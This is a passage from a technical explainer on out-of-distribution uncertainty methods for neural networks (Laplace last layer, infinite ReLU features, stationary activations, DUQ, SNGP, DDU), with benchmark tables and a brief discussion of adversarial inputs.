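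This agrees with the vote counts of ensembles, because the average far from the data is again a share of votes, here the share of draws from the Gaussian that favour the winning class. In the example, the mean is one standard deviation above zero, so this share is 84%. (The formula gives 83% because it is an approximation.) The Gaussian acts like an ensemble with infinitely many members, which can't be unanimous as long as v is positive and grows like d². A small sample can be unanimous, though. With ten draws, this happens about 18% of the time, and the computed confidence is then 1.

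The limit can still be very close to 1. Theorem 2.4 by Kristiadi and colleagues bounds it by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the Gaussian is narrowest. If w has length 1 and this variance is 0.01, the bound is 0.9999999.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that confidence falls with distance. In the example, confidence rises from 0.78 at d = 1 to 0.83 at d = 10. If the network has no bias terms, confidence rises along every ray from the origin except those where the logit is zero.

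Kristiadi and colleagues tested distant inputs directly by multiplying images of uniform noise by 2,000. The theorem covers only two classes, but these networks had 10 or 100:

| Trained on | Confidence on scaled noise, plain | Confidence on scaled noise, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, plain | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |
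| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 0.119 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 0.028 | 0.999 |

The method worked almost perfectly on three datasets and failed on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues nevertheless write that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. A more elaborate Laplace approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973 on MNIST, but only 0.84 to 0.94 on the other datasets.

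The gains were small on ordinary unfamiliar images. For example, AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.788 to 0.804 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

The method adds little computing time. For CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds without the method, whereas the all-layer version took 151 seconds for the same predictions. With two classes, the approximate formula never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

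The main drawback is lower confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the width of the Gaussian on both validation data and noise images, because a wide Gaussian lowers confidence everywhere. In a task with two easily confused MNIST digits, average confidence on the test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is probably far below the network's accuracy.

### Infinitely many ReLU features

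Confidence falls to the uniform level only if the variance grows faster than the square of the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many random ReLU features to the trained network.

With a single input x, each added feature is max(0, x − c), where the values of c are spread evenly over all positive numbers. At x, only the features with c below x are active, and each contributes $(x - c)^2$ to the variance. Up to a scale factor, the total is

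$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

With a fixed number of features, the variance would grow quadratically. Here it grows cubically because new features keep becoming active as x increases. A mirrored set of features covers negative inputs. Together, the two sets define a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean is zero, so it adds variance to each logit without changing the logit's mean.

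Adding $d^3/3$ to the variance in the earlier example changes the confidence as follows:

| Distance d | Confidence, Gaussian last layer | Confidence with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.764 |
| 100 | 0.831 | 0.628 |
| 1,000 | 0.831 | 0.543 |

Close to the origin, the extension hardly matters. Further out, the fraction in the confidence formula shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, so the confidence slowly approaches one half. Theorem 4 in the paper proves that, for any number of classes C, every class probability tends to 1/C for any nonzero input. The proof assumes a linear approximation of the network and a multi-class version of the confidence formula. Each draw still gives a nearly certain prediction, but the votes spread evenly over the classes, so predictive entropy and mutual information approach their maximum, log C.

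With several input features, the added variance is the average of the features' individual contributions. A single growing feature is enough to increase it, but if only one of 100 features grows, the input has to move about 100 times further to reach the same confidence, unless the scale factor is increased. The construction also assumes that the training data lie near the origin, which requires centring and rescaling the features first.

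In a test on scaled images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, the extended model's confidence reached the uniform level at fairly small scaling factors, while confidence with the Gaussian last layer alone levelled off above it. The difference between the two was largest for MNIST, where the earlier method had failed.

For ordinary unfamiliar images, Kristiadi and colleagues also add the random features to the hidden layers, because two images can be close in pixel values but far apart in a hidden layer. The table gives the FPR95, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar inputs per dataset:

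| Trained on | Plain | Deep ensemble | Gaussian last layer | Extension, tuned on familiar data | Extension, also tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the extension's benefit depended on tuning its scale with noise images as outliers. This tuning also made the confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate. The extension works on an already trained network and requires one more pass through it and some simple arithmetic.

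### Stationary activations

Changing the activation function can also make a network behave like a Gaussian process. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) designs activations that imitate the Matérn family of kernels. A kernel specifies how strongly a Gaussian process's values at two inputs are correlated. Matérn kernels are stationary, meaning that the correlation depends only on the difference between the inputs, and it fades as they move apart. Training examples therefore don't inform predictions at inputs far from all of them, and the uncertainty there returns to its level before training.

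The exact correspondence holds for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. In the smoothest case, the activation is a bump-shaped RBF that falls to zero on both sides. Along a path away from the data, each unit's weighted input eventually moves off the bump and its output falls to almost zero, unless the unit's weights are orthogonal to the path. With one hidden layer, only the output layer's biases then remain, so the prediction settles at a constant, which is close to uniform if the biases are similar.

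Meronen and colleagues report good accuracy and calibrated uncertainty on classification and regression benchmarks and on radar emitter identification. They attribute better uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs to local stationarity. Their approach uses different activations from ReLU, so it can't simply be added to a trained ReLU network the way a Gaussian last layer can.

### Feature collapse and DUQ

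Measuring distance in a hidden layer avoids the problem with pixel distances, but a classifier's hidden layers can discard anything that doesn't help separate the training classes. An unfamiliar input may then get the same features as a familiar one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse.

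They illustrate it with two features drawn from a standard normal distribution, where the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from some noise. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats (1, 1000) the same as (1, 0). Whether it should depends on what $x_2$ measures, which can't be determined from the labels alone. A doctor would want to know about the extreme value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

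Their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), compares the feature vector h(x) with a centre $e_c$ for each class:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centre vector and ℓ sets the scale. The model predicts the class with the largest $K_c$, and a low maximum indicates an unfamiliar input. The score doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

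Researchers had largely abandoned such networks in the 1990s, partly because vanishing gradients made them hard to train. For the correct class, DUQ's loss contains the term $-\log K_c$, a scaled squared distance. The gradient of this term with respect to the features grows with that distance, so the saturation of $K_c$ doesn't stop training. Each centre is a moving average of the features in its class.

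To counter feature collapse, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|^2 - 1\Big)^2$$

A one-sided penalty only stops the output from changing too fast, so a constant function satisfies it. The two-sided version also penalises a network whose output changes too little. van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out collapse, because the penalty has no effect on directions orthogonal to the gradient. The penalty also can't be satisfied everywhere. The sum of the $K_c$ lies between zero and the number of classes, so its slope can't stay near 1 along an endless path.

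On two-dimensional half-moons, the penalised network was certain only near the data. Without the penalty, or with the one-sided version, areas of high certainty extended far beyond the data. The results on images were:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
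| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On Fashion-MNIST, most of the gain came from replacing the softmax. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than a softmax network, and adding the penalty only brought it level with a small ensemble. DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.2%, compared with 94.1% for softmax. One training epoch took 103 seconds instead of 21, about as long as an epoch for five networks, but prediction was only 25% slower than with a single network.

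DUQ has been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network couldn't be trained to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper suggests the gradient penalty may be the cause and replaces it with spectral normalisation. DUQ worked after careful tuning, but its detection score with SVHN as the unfamiliar data varied considerably between runs (88.7 ± 6.3). The more stable DDU, described below, scored 89.6 ± 1.6.

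### SNGP

After every training step, spectral normalisation estimates how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen limit. It requires much less computation than a gradient penalty, which involves differentiating a gradient.

Its effect on feature collapse depends on residual connections, where a block outputs x + g(x) instead of g(x). If g can change the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, it can't cancel the x term. After B blocks, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

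$$(1 - \alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1 + \alpha)^B\,\|x - x'\|$$

The left side prevents collapse and the right side limits sensitivity. Liu and colleagues build SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) on this result. They argue that a two-sided gradient penalty is less suitable for residual networks, because it can push g towards zero and leave a block that does nothing.

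The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the lower factor is 0.0002 and the upper one is 130. The guarantee also can't cover a whole image classifier with fewer features than pixel values, because no continuous map from many dimensions to fewer can keep all inputs distinct. Distances between natural images might still be preserved, but an unfamiliar input may not be a natural image.

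SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which would be too expensive to compute exactly. Liu and colleagues approximate it with 1,024 fixed random features of the form

$$\Phi_j = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(w_j^\top h + b_j)$$

where D is the number of features. They then fit a Gaussian distribution over the weights applied to these features, much like a last-layer Laplace approximation.

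In an exact Gaussian process of this kind, the mean logit returns to zero far from the data and the variance rises to 1. The change in the mean lowers confidence more than the change in variance does. With a mean of 4, a variance of 1 would lower the confidence of a two-class model only from 0.98 to 0.97. But the approximation uses cosines, which don't fade with distance, so its mean logit keeps fluctuating instead of settling at zero. If the features h keep growing, the gradient doesn't vanish either. The model is usually uncertain far from the data if the fluctuations are small, but the formula gives no limit like the one in Theorem 3.2.

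On half-moons and a similar toy problem, SNGP's uncertainty rose in all directions away from the data, as it did with an exact Gaussian process. Without spectral normalisation, the uncertainty still mostly followed the decision boundary. The comparison on CIFAR-100 shows the contribution of each part. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a relative of the AUROC that depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are:

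| Method | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-10 | Prediction time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.882 | 0.745 | 5.2 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.879 | 0.745 | 6.2 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.876 | 0.746 | 6.8 ms |
| SNGP | 0.923 | 0.801 | 6.9 ms |
| DUQ | 0.878 | 0.732 | 6.5 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.888 | 0.780 | 42.1 ms |

Neither part of SNGP helped on its own, but together they beat the ensemble and took a sixth of its prediction time. SNGP's accuracy was 79.9%, practically the same as the plain network's 79.8%. Liu and colleagues chose an uncertainty score that works better for distance-aware models, which may have favoured SNGP somewhat.

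SNGP also works for text. It raised a BERT language model's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969 at detecting requests outside the 150 services the model was trained on. The Gaussian process layer alone raised it to 0.941.

A longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), recommends using the distance to the decision boundary as well as the distance to the training data. An ambiguous digit is close to the boundary but not far from the data, so a score based only on distance from the data would miss it.

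### DDU

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, ask whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features. A low density under this mixture indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

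Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU detects unfamiliar inputs better than DUQ and SNGP, and that it matches deep ensembles with less computation on several benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. If these results hold, well-behaved features matter more than the choice of output layer.

DDU also behaves differently from most of the other methods far from the data. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so the score keeps changing and its gradient grows. Suppose the toy network's two hidden units are the features and a class has a Gaussian with unit variance centred on the features of (1, 2). The negative log density is then 365 higher at (10, 20) than at (1, 2), and about 44,000 higher at (100, 200). Unlike an ensemble's entropy, this score can be used to identify which of two distant inputs is further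 away.

The exception is a direction in which the features stop changing. In the quarter of the plane where both hidden units are off, the negative log density stays only 2 higher than at the centre, regardless of distance. DUQ has the same weakness because it also depends on the features. The lower bound for residual blocks would rule out such directions if it held for the whole network.

The softmax output in DDU still saturates, so the entropy of a distant input is close to zero. A user has to check the density first, because the input would look unambiguous from its entropy alone.

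DUQ and DDU are still in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, implements them and computes DDU's two scores in the same way, from the feature density and the softmax entropy. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes these methods as attractive when predictions have to be fast, but limited because a single network, unlike an ensemble, can't represent several distinct explanations of the data. It also cites 2022 findings by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such scores depends on the architecture and training details, which fits the difficulties with DUQ.

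### Distant inputs, unfamiliar images and attacks

The main experiments for these methods cover very different kinds of unusual input:

| Method | Distant inputs | Ordinary unfamiliar data | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCU | Two-dimensional toy data | Yes | Noise images altered to raise confidence |
| Gaussian last layer | Scaled noise and scaled test images | Yes | No |
| Infinite-feature extension | Scaled test images | Yes | No |
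| DUQ | Two-dimensional toy data | Yes | No |
| SNGP | Two-dimensional toy data | Yes | No |

Only the two methods by Kristiadi and colleagues were tested on image classifiers at the distances where the ReLU theorems apply. None of these experiments included adversarial examples made from familiar images, so good results on SVHN or scaled noise don't show that any of the methods would detect an attack.

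DUQ and DDU may not detect adversarial examples, because an attacker can try to move an image's features into the middle of another class, where DUQ's kernel value and DDU's density are both high. Spectral normalisation limits how far a small change can move the features, but the upper factor of 130 in the earlier example is too loose to help. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 0.01 moves the image by a distance of 0.55, so its features could move by up to 72.

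Meinke and Hein's test includes a detector similar to DDU, which measures the distance to each class in the last hidden layer but doesn't use spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10, it separated uniform noise from real images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. After the search for nearby noise images with better scores, its AUROC fell to 0.000. A score that stays sensitive to distance also gives an attacker a usable gradient.
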